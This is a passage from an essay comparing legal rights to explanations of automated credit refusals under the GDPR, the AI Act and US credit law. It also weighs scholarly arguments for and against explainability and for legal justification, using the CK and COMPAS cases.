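The amending regulation deals with discrimination separately. In exceptional cases, developers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, is not enough. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This makes outcome audits easier, since an auditor cannot compare approval rates between groups without knowing who belongs to which group. A bank that uses someone else's system may do the same, but this provision does not require it to.

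Other parts of the same legislative package, including proposed changes to the GDPR, are still under negotiation. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the German security firm usd expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

### Refusals and discrimination in US credit law

US credit law treats the duty to give reasons separately from the ban on discrimination. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must state its specific reasons in an adverse-action notice. It cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently. Similarly, the lender could tell the woman refused under the two-year rule that her time in the job had counted against her, without telling her that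 two years would have been enough.

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this duty to machine learning in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which told lenders that they could not use an algorithm so complex that it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. CFPB (2023) added that lenders could not pick reasons from its sample forms that did not accurately describe the refusal. The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the duty remains because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

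The rules on discrimination have changed more. From 1977, Regulation B referred to an "effects test", which covered indirect discrimination. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that a final rule published in April 2026 removed the test, effective 21 July. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already stopped using the test in supervision and enforcement, and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

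The CFPB holds that the Act never allowed such tests, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* explains. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer law organisation NCLC, replies that this contradicts some 50 years of consistent practice by Congress, courts and regulators. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority. The test still applies under federal housing law and some state laws, so LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) expects the change to matter most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans.

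Suppose the two-year rule leads a bank to refuse personal loans to women more often than to men. Under the effects test, the difference in refusal rates could have started a case, and the bank might have had to defend its rule. Under the new federal rule, women would need evidence that the bank treated them differently because of their sex, and a matched test could not supply it if the bank applied the two-year rule equally to everyone. Testing for discrimination directly, as Krishnan advises, is still a sound way to find it, but a refused applicant gains little from an audit if no regulator or court will act on the result.

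The table compares what these laws ask for.

| Law | Description of the process | Justification | Grounds for a challenge | Protection from discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes | No | Yes, as the main purpose | In part, by restricting the use of sensitive data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Yes | In part, by limiting the data to relevant finances | Yes | Only indirectly |
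| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | Unclear | Not expressly | Only indirectly |
| US duty to state reasons | In part | No | Only indirectly | Only indirectly |
| US ban on credit discrimination | No | Only for practices that someone challenges | Yes | Yes, but more narrowly since 2026 |

### The functions of giving reasons

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four functions of reason-giving in law, using the term to cover both explanations and justifications. Giving reasons leads to better and fairer decisions, because officials who have to defend a decision take more care over it. It supports due process, since a person who knows the reasons can prepare an appeal or judge its chances. It respects people's autonomy by treating them as more than objects of coercion. It also strengthens the decision-maker's authority, because people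 accept decisions more readily when they come with reasons.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that giving reasons serves four purposes in law: it improves decisions, helps people challenge them, acknowledges people's autonomy, and strengthens the decision maker's authority. They argue that machine-generated explanations for end users serve only the last. A model has no reputation to protect and does not become more careful because somebody will read an explanation of its output. Methods such as SHAP provide clues that an expert has to follow up, so they are of little use to a layperson preparing an appeal. A company that expects a challenge also has reason to choose a misleading explanation. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also doubt that a machine can acknowledge anyone's autonomy.

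But such explanations can be persuasive. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. They also cite evidence that GPT-4 could explain wrong answers coherently. They conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good, but admit they have no alternative.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues' argument about better decisions focuses on the model, but people at the bank choose the model, the threshold and the two-year rule. Having to explain refusals might make those people more careful. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that such effects may exist, but expect them to be small and call for more research. Górski gives some evidence that the law influences lenders. Legal requirements are one of the main reasons financial institutions adopt internal rules on explanation,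 and banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough. This does not show that they make better decisions as a result.

The due process argument works well against a chart of SHAP values, but less well against the explanation the Court of Justice described, which has to be both intelligible and true. CK's case shows the danger of explanations that are neither. The phrase "equal weighting" sounded fair, but she could learn nothing from it about the assessment that led to her being refused the contract.

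### Legal justification as the standard

Górski agrees that technical explanations fail consumers, and calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply formally without helping anybody. Górski cites studies in which lawyers, who are used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, were unsure what to make of the passages of text that LIME, SHAP and a similar method had marked as important.

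The proposed remedy rests on the distinction between explaining and justifying a decision, which Górski also calls the contexts of discovery and justification. Like Krishnan, Górski points out that nobody wants a report of firing neurons. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them. Górski thinks a bank should give a refused applicant the same, including any relevant terms of the contract. A Polish court cannot justify its judgment merely by saying that an expert it consulted decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank likewise should not be able to justify a refusal merely by citing a credit score.

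Górski finds support for this in existing law. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. Under European guidelines on the GDPR, companies should explain why the categories of data they use are relevant, and Berlin's data protection authority requires a justification for automated decisions. These are signs that some institutions want more than a description, though the Court of Justice did not require more.

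A person who has been given a justification for a decision may still need an account of the process behind it. CK already had something like a justification, because the phone company had told her that she was not creditworthy enough, and a company may reasonably refuse customers who are unlikely to pay. But she had no way of finding out why the agency had rated her so badly. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that people cannot make full use of their right to contest a decision if they cannot understand the reasons that led to it.

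Górski mentions a case that involves the same problem. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted the secrecy of COMPAS, the tool that rates the risk of reoffending, where the decision had a separate rationale. That rationale might justify a sentence, but a defendant could not use it to check whether the tool had made an error or how much the score had influenced the judge.

Górski's full position allows for this, because Górski wants both justifications and technical explanations, and wants people to translate the technical results for consumers. Górski also suggests that language models could draft the justifications, supported by a set of logical rules. The drafts would need strict checks, since a model could give fluent reasons for a wrong decision, which is what Wasserman Rozen and colleagues fear.

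### Legal demands and what people receive

Legal texts are good evidence that institutions want people to be able to challenge decisions and see descriptions of the process as a way to make that possible. They are weaker evidence that the demand for these descriptions is coherent. The GDPR is equally binding in every official language, but the versions of Article 15 differ. The Dutch and Portuguese texts require "useful" information, the Romanian "relevant" information, and the Spanish and Polish "significant" information. The English word "meaningful" can mean intelligible or valuable. The Court of Justice treated these meanings as complementary and required companies to satisfy all of them.

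That is a reasonable way to interpret a law, but it does not guarantee that a single explanation can serve every purpose. For a model with thousands of inputs, a complete account of what affected the result may be too long for anyone to follow, and a short one may leave out the input an applicant would have challenged. Whether lenders can avoid this conflict depends on their models and on what applicants can understand, and a court cannot settle either by interpreting a word.

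A legal right to an explanation is also weak evidence that people receive one. CK won her case in Austria in October 2019. When the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later, she still had no adequate explanation of why she was refused a €10 phone contract, and the case had to go back to the court in Vienna. Even if the agency then gave her a concise and intelligible account, she might need a regulator or a judge to find out whether it was true.
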